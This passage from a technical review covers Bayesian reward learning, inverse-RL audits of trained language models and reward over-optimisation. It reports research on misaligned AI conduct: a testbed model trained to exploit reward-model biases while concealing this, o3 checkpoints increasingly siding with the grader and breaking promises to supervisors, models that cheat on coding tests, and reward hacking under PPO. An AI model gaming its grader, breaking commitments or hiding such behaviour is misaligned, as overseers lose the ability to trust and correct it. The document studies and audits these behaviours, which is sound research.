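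Even well-chosen standard deviations for single tokens would not give the uncertainty of a whole response. As the first section explained, behaviour can determine the total reward of a response but not how it is divided among the tokens. Suppose a response has two tokens, each with a standard Gaussian prior, and the data give their total reward with a standard error of 0.1. In the exact posterior, the standard deviation is 0.71 for each token's reward but only 0.10 for the total, because the two rewards are negatively correlated. AVA's reward head outputs a separate Gaussian for each token and cannot represent this correlation. Combining the correct standard deviations as if the rewards were independent would give 1.00 for the total, ten times too much. The best mean-field approximation would instead give each token 0.10, about a seventh of the correct value.

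### Successors and alternatives

No one appears to have independently replicated AVA. Its one direct successor, X-KD, applies the same objective to distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. Cai and Yuan add AVRIL's two reward terms to existing distillation losses, so that the student also models the reward the teacher was trained on. The teacher was a T5 model with 780 million parameters, and the students had 77 or 250 million.

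The gains are small. Adding the reward terms to generalised knowledge distillation, the strongest of the three losses Cai and Yuan extended, raised the smaller student's summarisation score from 13.62 to 13.81 and its translation score from 26.61 to 26.73. Its accuracy in school mathematics stayed at 12.35 per cent. The largest gain, from 9.17 to 10.53 per cent, was in mathematics with a simpler loss. Cai and Yuan also distilled Llama-2-7B from its written answers alone, and GPT-4 preferred the X-KD student's summaries in 48.3 per cent of cases and the ordinary student's in 43.0 per cent. They did not evaluate the learned reward.

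It is unclear whether the reward terms caused these gains. With $\lambda=0.001$, a standard Gaussian prior and a reward distribution close to it, the TD penalty reduces to $0.0005\,\delta_t^2$. When $\alpha=1$, the TD errors lie between about −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most about 0.0005 per token. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 makes the penalty about a hundred times smaller, yet Cai and Yuan found that X-KD still beat the ordinary methods in summarisation. They also report that results peaked at $\lambda=0.001$ and declined as $\lambda$ rose to 0.002, a sensitivity they list as a limitation. The published comparison gives no spread between runs, so chance could account for some of these differences.

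Other recent methods give each token a single reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that SFT on tokens is equivalent to a simplified form of IQ-Learn, and extracts a reward for every token from the finished SFT model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Q-RM, which trains a separate model on preference data to output token-level Q-values. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) starts with a reward for each sentence and learns weights that divide it among the tokens. The weights in each sentence add up to 1, so the token rewards add up to the sentence's reward.

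Separating the reward from the token probabilities may be an advantage. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities tend to generalise worse than those from a dedicated output layer, even with the same data, loss and underlying model. AVA has such a layer, its reward head, but trains it to agree with TD errors computed from the language model's token probabilities.

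Two variational reward models avoid AVRIL's shortcut by learning only from comparisons, whose likelihood needs no Q-values. *VRM* (2026) treats the importance of different objectives and the semantic features of a response as uncertain quantities and combines them into a reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses non-negative uncertain quantities, with a prior that favours a few large ones. Both models maximise an ELBO, so their sampled quantities have to explain the annotators' choices, whereas AVA's sampled rewards do not. However, both score whole responses rather than providing a distribution for each token.

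An ELBO does not guarantee calibration either, as the mean-field examples showed. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a test that would also apply to AVA. A reward model should give upper and lower bounds for each reward, and its predictions should match both the annotators' choices and the true probabilities of those choices. AVA's Gaussians already provide such bounds, so the test would only require preference data with enough votes per pair to estimate those probabilities, without any retraining.

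## Auditing what a trained model optimises

Researchers can also apply IRL to a trained language model to find out what it learned to optimise. The model serves as the demonstrator and can supply any number of demonstrations. In an experiment, the researchers also know which reward produced the model's behaviour, so they can compare it with the reward that IRL infers.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

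Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this idea on two small Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They trained each model with PPO to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward with a variant of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method:

1. Pair a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic output from the original model for the same prompt.
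2. Give each output $o$ a score $w\cdot h(o)+b$, where $h(o)$ is the hidden state of a frozen copy of the original model.
3. Adjust $w$ and $b$ to increase $x$, the non-toxic output's score minus the toxic one's. The loss is $-x$ if the order is right and $-2x$ if it is wrong, so misranked pairs count double.

The reward from the smaller model correctly classified 84.2 per cent of 500 labelled comments, half of them toxic, and the reward from the larger model 88.5 per cent. In an appendix, however, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2 per cent of the non-toxic test comments but only half of the toxic ones, which amounts to 74.6 per cent accuracy on a balanced test set. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from a different threshold or point in training.

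The demonstrations were also close to ideal. The training pool was 1,500 comments from a public toxicity dataset, which seem to have stood in for the outputs of a model before and after perfect detoxification. When Joselowitz and colleagues used models whose toxicity training had barely changed their outputs, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. They suggest using such failures to detect bad training, but an auditor who gets this result can't tell whether the training or the IRL method failed.

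They then trained the original models again, this time on the inferred rewards, and measured how often the results wrote toxic text:

| Model | Before PPO | PPO, true reward | PPO, inferred reward | PPO, reward inferred after failed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The smaller model's inferred reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model is an easy test because the true reward had reduced its toxicity by only 1.5 points.

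Individual scores show that the inferred rewards measure more than toxicity. Joselowitz and colleagues paraphrased a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article. The true reward stayed at about 5.2, but the smaller model's inferred reward fell from 14.3 to 6.6 and the larger model's from 18.3 to 7.8. Removing an insult from another comment raised the true reward from 1.3 to 4.1, while the smaller model's inferred reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

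Training for 60 epochs produced 60 versions of the reward. Eight of the smaller model's versions classified comments about equally well but gave them very different scores. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, since a developer can choose a version that suits the task or average several. However, these are snapshots of one training run, not a sample of the plausible rewards. Also, once most pairs are in the right order, the published loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so some of the variation in scores may only reflect when each snapshot was taken.

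### A posterior from paired outputs

Several of the same researchers replaced the snapshots with a reward posterior. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage audit: infer the posterior, examine its uncertainty, and train a model on the inferred reward.

They used six models, ranging from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Llama-3.2-1B, and trained each to avoid toxic text with PPO and a toxicity classifier. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, the original models wrote toxic continuations 12 to 26 per cent of the time, and most of the trained ones 2 per cent or less. For each prompt, the audit takes a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model, $o^+$, and one from the original, $o^-$. The reward is linear, $R(o)=\theta\cdot\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is the average of the model's internal states over the text. The weights $\theta$ have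 a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model with the trained model's output as the preferred one:

$$p(D\mid\theta)=\prod_i \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot d_i\big),\qquad d_i=\phi(o_i^+)-\phi(o_i^-).$$

Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a mean-field Gaussian and maximise a true ELBO, without AVRIL's shortcuts.

Nobody actually compared the two outputs, so it may seem odd to treat them as a preference. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy justifies it. If PPO reached that optimum, with the original model as the reference and a penalty weight $\kappa$, then

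$$\log\frac{\pi_E(o^+)}{\pi_B(o^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_E(o^-)}{\pi_B(o^-)}=\frac{R^*(o^+)-R^*(o^-)}{\kappa},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the trained model, $\pi_B$ the original and $R^*$ the true reward. The left side is the log-odds that the first output came from the trained model and the second from the original, and not the other way round. Telling the two models' outputs apart is therefore the same problem as Bradley–Terry inference with the reward $R^*/\kappa$. If $\kappa=0.5$ and two outputs differ in reward by 1, the better one came from the trained model with probability 88 per cent.

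This argument requires random outputs from both models. If an auditor instead selects non-toxic outputs from one model and toxic outputs from the other, as in the max-margin method, the inferred reward will penalise toxicity whatever the model was trained to do. The log-ratio also contains only what changed between the two models, so any goal that the original model had cancels out. The auditor also needs the original model, which outsiders rarely have. An auditor who has both models' token probabilities can calculate the log-ratio directly, as in DPO, and needs IRL only to summarise it or to score text without running both models.

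Bou and colleagues report that larger models gave more accurate and generally better-calibrated rewards. For Llama-3.2-1B, the predicted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies for both pairs and single texts. But for single texts, the researchers first applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to labelled outcomes and so corrects many calibration errors by itself. Matching frequencies also does not test the posterior over the weights. Testing the posterior would require known true weights, as in the gridworlds, and a toxicity classifier has no true weights on Llama's internal states.

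### Why the posterior always contracts

In the second stage, Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five equal rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next. After each round, they calculate the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the posterior's overall spread. It fell in every round for Llama-3.2-1B. They take this as direct evidence that the audit reduces the ambiguity of the reward, and propose that any increase would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified model.

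The log-determinant could not have done anything else. To see why, set the derivative of the ELBO with respect to the variance $v_j$ of one weight to zero. The result is

$$\frac{1}{v_j^{\text{new}}}=\frac{1}{v_j^{\text{old}}}+\alpha^2\sum_i d_{ij}^2\,E_q\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the difference in feature $j$ within pair $i$, and $p_i=\sigma(\alpha\,\theta\cdot d_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded order. A square and a product of two probabilities are never negative, so each round leaves the variance the same or makes it smaller. This holds for any data, including pairs with randomly assigned labels. If the posterior ever expanded, the optimiser would have failed to converge.

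Random labels can even narrow the posterior more than informative ones, because $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half. Suppose there is a single feature, which differs by 1 within each of 100 pairs, and its weight has a standard Gaussian prior. With $\alpha=1$, the variational posterior depends on how often the trained model's output is the one with more of the feature:

| Pairs in which the trained model's output has more of the feature | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
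|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 of 100 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

The first row is correct. If the reward is linear, 50 out of 100 is good evidence that this feature doesn't matter. But an auditor who looks only at the spread would conclude that the first case had identified the objective best.

The mean-field approximation makes this worse because its posterior is too narrow when the data don't determine correlated weights individually. If a second feature always changed together with the one in the example, the difference between their two weights would still have the prior's standard deviation of 1.4 under the exact posterior, given the 50-to-50 data. Under the mean-field posterior, that standard deviation would be 0.28 after 100 pairs and would approach zero as more pairs were added. Language models' internal states have many correlated entries, so this could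 affect a large part of the posterior.

Bou and colleagues' comparison supports this reading. The log-determinant was −897 with five rounds and −196 with a single round, yet accuracy was 75.2 per cent with five and 76.0 per cent with one. The paper doesn't state how much data the single round used. If these figures are for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, and the prior variance was 1, the typical variance fell to 91 per cent of its prior value after one round and to 65 per cent after five. Precision would then have risen by about 0.10 and 0.55, roughly as expected if the single round used a fifth of the data. Even after five rounds, the prior would account for most of a typical weight's precision.

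Accuracy on pairs rose and calibration errors fell from the first of the five rounds to the last, which is better evidence that the reward improved. A useful control would repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. The log-determinant would still fall, but accuracy on held-out pairs would stay near 50 per cent.

### Uncertainty as distance

The second stage also tests whether the posterior is less certain about unfamiliar text. Across texts, the variance of the reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which measures how unusual a text's features are. Bou and colleagues conclude that auditors can reliably use this variance to identify inputs on which they shouldn't trust the reward model.

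Most of this correlation follows from the form of the model. With a linear reward and independent weights, the variance for a text is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)]=\sum_j v_j\,\phi_j(o)^2.$$

Bou and colleagues standardise the features to have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data. If the features were uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance would be $\sum_j\phi_j(o)^2$, the same sum without the weights $v_j$. All the $v_j$ are equal under the prior, so the two quantities would be proportional before the audit used any pairs. Correlated features and unequal variances weaken the link, but a value near 1 is still unsurprising and gives little evidence that the audit has learned the reward. An auditor can still use the variance to flag unfamiliar text, but could do much the same with the distance alone.

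Bou and colleagues also added irrelevant keywords to prompts and found higher uncertainty for the resulting texts. The same formula probably explains this result, since unusual words move the features away from their average. A shortcut that is common in the training pairs would be more dangerous. For example, if the toxicity training had also made outputs shorter, the posterior could reward shortness with little uncertainty, and no text of ordinary length would look unusual.

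The audit is also less certain about single texts than about pairs. By the third round, the median uncertainty about which output in a pair came from the trained model was close to zero. For single texts, the average uncertainty fell only from 0.64 to 0.57, where 0.69 corresponds to a coin flip and 0.57 to a prediction with about 74 per cent confidence. Bou and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to texts that are inherently ambiguous. Another possible reason is that comparisons do not determine the reward's absolute level, so the zero point for judging a single text comes from the linear form and the standardised features.

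### Training on the inferred reward

In the third stage, Bou and colleagues train the original model with PPO on the inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true reward. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking. Llama-3.2-1B learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" or "Mcument?)", and its toxicity was higher than with later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the continuations were fluent and mostly on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

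Bou and colleagues conclude that a posterior must contract before anyone trains on it, but PPO used only the posterior mean, $\hat R(o)=\mu\cdot\phi(o)$, so the variances had no direct effect on training. The later means are also based on two to five times as many pairs as the first, which is enough to explain why they are better. One could test this by fitting a single reward to all the pairs at once, by MAP or variational inference, and running PPO on it. If that reward worked as well as the fifth-round reward, the gain would come from the additional data and not from updating in rounds.

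Successful retraining is also weak evidence about what the first model optimised, because any competent toxicity classifier would reproduce the drop in toxicity when used as the reward, even if it was not the reward that caused the original drop. In a real audit, nobody would have the true reward for comparison.

Sampling from the posterior would directly check the first stage. The posterior has a single peak because the log-likelihood is concave and the prior is Gaussian. With 10,000 pairs and 2,048 weights, each gradient takes about 40 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could therefore produce a reference posterior, as ValueWalk did for gridworlds, and show which combinations of weights remain uncertain. It would not test whether the features or the likelihood were right.

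Testing an IRL audit requires models whose objectives are known but harder to guess than low toxicity. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one such model as a testbed for audit methods. It is trained to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing that it does so, and it replicates a model that four teams of human auditors had investigated earlier. An IRL audit would pass if it found the exploited biases without auditors specifying them in advance.

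### Changing what the model believes

Even a perfect audit of this kind can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same outputs. A model trained with reinforcement learning might do what its developers want, or it might do whatever it predicts the grader (the program that scores its outputs) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same way in either case, so examining more outputs doesn't help.

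Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get around this by changing what the model believes about its grader. This is similar to observing the cart under a second discount factor, except that the researchers alter the agent's picture of its environment. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style while the developers prefer the opposite. The other set swaps the two preferences. If $f$ is the style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developers, the measure is

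$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}P(f\mid G\text{ wants }f,\,D\text{ opposes it})-\operatorname{logit}P(f\mid G\text{ opposes }f,\,D\text{ wants it}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The opposing preferences are essential because in early experiments, where the documents described only one party's wishes, the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same. Højmark and colleagues also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test and respond to what they infer the tester wants.

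To validate the measure, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it was correct for the grader and leadership versions, but it showed the user version slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues think that this version had learned its goal less thoroughly, since the unmodified model already favoured the grader.

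They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law grew during training. Preferences in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results on some of the other tasks were mixed.

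In a further experiment, the documents set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

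In each case, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference in the documents. The late checkpoint therefore broke its promise far less often when leadership wanted the task finished than when leadership demanded honesty. A second evaluation, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Such an experiment is much more informative than additional ordinary outputs. For a rough calculation, suppose a model that follows its developers breaks the promise 9 per cent of the time when they demand honesty, and a model that follows the grader breaks it 87 per cent of the time when the grader rewards finishing. If the developers demand honesty while the grader rewards finishing, a broken promise is almost 10 times as likely from a model that follows the grader. If both reward honesty, more outputs do not help distinguish the two explanations.

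Another check used models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them independently. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points. This smaller increase matches Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

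Fine-tuning might change more than the intended beliefs, and a result near zero could mean either that the model ignores its grader or that fine-tuning did not instil the beliefs. In the honesty experiment, both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Differences between checkpoints are more reliable than absolute levels, because any bias in the documents affects every checkpoint. But the upward trend comes from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether false documents will continue to work on more capable models.

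The experiment also requires the researchers to name the competing objectives in advance. An inferred reward could help them do this, even if its uncertainty estimates are poor. If an audit of outputs found a high weight on some unexpected feature, such as confident wording, researchers could write documents in which the grader and the developers disagree about that feature, then test which of the two the model follows.

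## Using reward uncertainty while training a language model

Developers can use a reward posterior to audit an objective for flaws after training. They can also use it during training to limit how far a language model exploits mistakes in its reward model.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used its labels on 90,000 pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which selects the response with the highest proxy score out of $n$, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

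The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Any further search makes the chosen response worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

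Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence acted like early stopping, since it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

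It was unclear how much optimisation a given amount of data supports until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A fit to $\log M$ was almost as good for the smallest proxy but worse for the larger ones. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40 per cent.

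Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit of this form for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussians. The limit holds however the learner uses the comparisons, so in that model even a learner with the exact posterior could not exceed it. They recommend a divergence budget that grows with $\log M$, so in best-of-n, $n$ can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

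### Why a single estimate invites it

Part of the effect is ordinary selection bias. Suppose a proxy score $\hat x$ is the true reward plus independent noise, both Gaussian with mean zero. Gao and colleagues point out that the expected true reward is then

$$E[x\mid\hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

A response's true reward can be estimated by its posterior mean, with the spread of true rewards as the prior. If true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a familiar kind of response that scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected true reward of 2.4. A strange one that scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected true reward of 1. A reward model that outputs only the scores ranks the strange response higher.

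If the noise variance were the same for every response, the correction would not change their order, and the gold score would be lower than predicted but would never fall during optimisation. Since it does fall, the errors must be larger or more systematic for some responses than for others, and strong optimisation moves the policy toward those responses.

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still applies here because the penalty for moving away from the reference model does not depend on the reward. To maximize average return, a developer needs only the posterior mean, and an exact posterior mean would already include the correction above. Subtracting an amount for uncertainty makes sense if the developer wants to avoid bad outcomes, as with the cautious policies in the gridworlds. It also makes sense if the approximate posterior's mean may be too high for unfamiliar text, because a wide spread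 is a warning of that error.

### Penalising uncertain responses

Suppose a language model writes three answers to a prompt, and five reward models trained with different random seeds score them. Answer A is plain and correct, B is more ambitious, and C repeats impressive phrases.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
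| A | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | **1.00** | 1.00 | **0.94** | **0.9** |
| B | 1.9, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.20 | **1.08** | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| C | 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.0, −0.5 | **1.40** | 0.28 | −0.10 | −0.5 |

C ranks first by the mean, B under the variance penalty, and A under the last two rules. For a Gaussian, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is the same as optimising a low quantile. For example, the tenth percentile is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. Using the lowest of five scores is a noisier way to do the same thing.

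Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\kappa\log E\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big].$$

The formula gives the expected reward after an adversary has shifted the posterior towards low rewards, with a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of KL divergence. The result approaches the mean as $\kappa$ becomes very large and the lowest score as it becomes very small. For a Gaussian posterior, it is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\kappa)$. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL weight from RLHF as $\kappa$, so that no penalty weight would need tuning, though they note that the two need not be equal.

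That choice can be extreme. With a KL weight of 0.01, the variance has a weight of 50, so the Gaussian version gives response B a score of −10.4. The exact formula gives 0.52, just above the lowest of the five scores. The variance estimate is also poor with only five members, with a typical relative error of about 71 per cent.

Hahami and colleagues derive a second version with the opposite signs, which raises the reward of responses whose reward is uncertain. This version results from averaging $e^{r/\kappa}$ over the posterior. They describe it as the Bayesian answer, but averaging the RLHF objective itself over the posterior gives the plain mean reward.

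*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict quantiles, adjusts the intervals on held-out data until they have the right coverage, and uses them during reinforcement learning. Guarantees from this kind of adjustment normally require new responses to resemble the held-out ones, but a policy gradually stops producing such responses as it trains.

### A Laplace approximation over adapters

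Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, obtain a posterior from a single trained reward model. They fine-tune it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices. The Laplace approximation then has three steps:

1. Train the adapter weights as usual, which gives the MAP estimate.
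2. Approximate the log-posterior around this peak by a quadratic. The result is a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the curvature at the peak.
3. Treat the reward as linear in the adapter weights near the peak. If $g$ is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to those weights, the variance of the reward is $g^\top\Sigma g$.

The earlier example with four votes out of five used the same approximation. The MAP difference was 0.68 and the curvature there is 2.12, so the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2.12} = 0.69$. If the two responses differed by one unit of politeness and the reward is linear in politeness, a response with $f$ units more politeness than usual gains a mean reward of $0.68f$ with a variance of $0.47f^2$. The mean gain minus half the variance is highest at $f=1.4$ and negative beyond $f=2.9$. A standard-deviation penalty grows in proportion to $f$,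 as the mean gain does, so if its weight is too small to cancel the gain at $f=1$, it is also too small at any larger $f$.

Yang and colleagues tested both penalties with a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. One over-optimised model answered a question about companies by repeating "quality and quality and ensure compliance", which the proxy scored 7.1 and the gold model scored −0.9. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score under the ordinary reward model eventually fell, and both penalties reduced this fall by similar amounts. The paper shows these gains only as curves. Its conclusion also mentions a gain in RLHF, but the results it presents are for best-of-n.

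The method needs only one training run, plus the curvature calculation and a gradient for each response it scores. However, it describes the posterior around only one peak, so it misses any other weights that fit the comparisons equally well.

### Ensembles

Training several reward models is simpler but takes more computation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They tested these both with correct labels and with 25 per cent of labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators.

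In best-of-n sampling, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single proxy, by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Of the three, only the mean still over-optimised with noisy labels. Under PPO, the other two needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced its performance.

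Such an ensemble only loosely approximates a posterior. If the members share frozen features and train only a linear output layer with a penalty on its weights, the objective has one peak and every fully trained member reaches it. In the politeness example, all five members would give 0.68, so their standard deviation would be zero, while the posterior's is 0.69. One of the ensembles in *RewardUQ* avoids this by pulling each member towards its own random starting weights. If those weights came from the prior, the members in the example would have a standard deviation of about 0.47, which is closer but still too small.

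Results for lightweight ensembles are mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports less over-optimisation with three linear heads on one shared network than with a single reward model. Yang and colleagues cite another study in which ensembles of last layers helped little, while ensembles of LoRA adapters did about as well as full ensembles in best-of-n sampling. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles with Laplace approximations and found that model size and initialisation had the most effect. Most earlier work started from generic pre-trained models and would probably have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling.

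### Errors that every member shares

A fourth response in the example could turn a simple answer into a numbered list. If all five reward models score lists highly and give this response 1.6, every rule in the table would select it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. In their helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After RLHF with an ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward measured summary quality, but became shorter and lost their numbers when it measured factual accuracy. The individual reward models in the ensemble showed the same tendencies.

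Suppose the error of each reward model in an ensemble is the sum of a shared part with variance $b^2$ and an independent part with variance $s^2$. The mean of $K$ models has an error variance of $b^2+s^2/K$, but the disagreement among them reflects only $s^2$. If both variances are 1, averaging five models reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and no number of models can bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the optimal policy for the models' shared, biased reward.

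Ensemble members share fewer errors when they differ in more than the last stage of training. Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained five T5 models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the SFT model's output 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble of five fine-tunings of one pre-trained model raised this to 87.3 per cent, and an ensemble of five separately pre-trained models raised it to 90 per cent. However, few developers can afford to pre-train a large model five times, and using these more varied ensembles still led to the lists and long summaries.

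A Laplace posterior over the weights of a linear reward has a related limitation, because it gives no probability to the reward being nonlinear. If 400 out of 500 votes favour the politer response, the weight on politeness has a posterior mean of 1.37 and a variance of about 0.012. The variance is small because the data determine the weight well, so the earlier variance penalty now allows the policy to add 112 units of politeness before the penalised reward starts to fall.

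### Uncertainty or averaging?

An ensemble both averages the scores and measures their spread, and much of its benefit seems to come from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining the scores. Using the mean was usually best or close to it, and using the lowest score was generally worse. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem would predict this if the ensemble mean is close to the posterior mean.

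The main counterexample is Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels, where optimising the mean led to over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Under PPO, the mean did best with a KL penalty ten times larger than the one used with the cautious rules. This study differs from Eisenstein and colleagues' in more than the amount of noise, because its labels came from a gold model rather than from people.

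Yang and colleagues' single Laplace model is a cleaner test because it leaves the mean reward at the MAP value, so any gain must come from the penalty. Yet the penalty may work mainly because it keeps the policy near familiar text. With a linear reward, the Laplace variance measures distance from the training data, as it did in the audit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises such a distance directly, by comparing a response's internal features with those of the SFT model's responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise subtracts a term that should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones, and applies it to best-of-n on mathematics and reasoning problems. Comparing these penalties with a reward posterior, at the same KL divergence and with the same mean reward, would show whether the posterior adds anything. Neither AVA nor the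 audit by Bou and colleagues helps to answer this, since both train on the mean reward alone.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Uncertainty can also guide the collection of data. The usual score for a pair of responses is again the expected information gain, computed here from an ensemble:

$$U = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is member $k$'s probability that the first response wins and $H$ is the entropy. If every member gives 50 per cent, $U$ is zero, because they agree that the choice is a coin flip. If half give 90 per cent and half give 10 per cent, the average is the same but $U$ is 0.53 bits.

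Pairs are labelled in large batches, and the highest-scoring ones often resemble each other. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) therefore add a second term to the score that favours prompts far from those already chosen, and update it after every selection within a batch. Their ensemble consists of small networks on top of a frozen language model, so they compute the model's features once and can train the whole ensemble on one graphics card, even when the language model has 140 billion parameters.

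The experiments used a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The method needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out preferences equally well, and 68 per cent fewer on news articles, which were absent from the pool. The saving was about the same with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Selecting by $U$ alone was no better than random on the Reddit data, and only about 70 per cent of the prompts in its batches were distinct. An ablation showed that both terms contributed, so the uncertainty estimates were useful but not sufficient.

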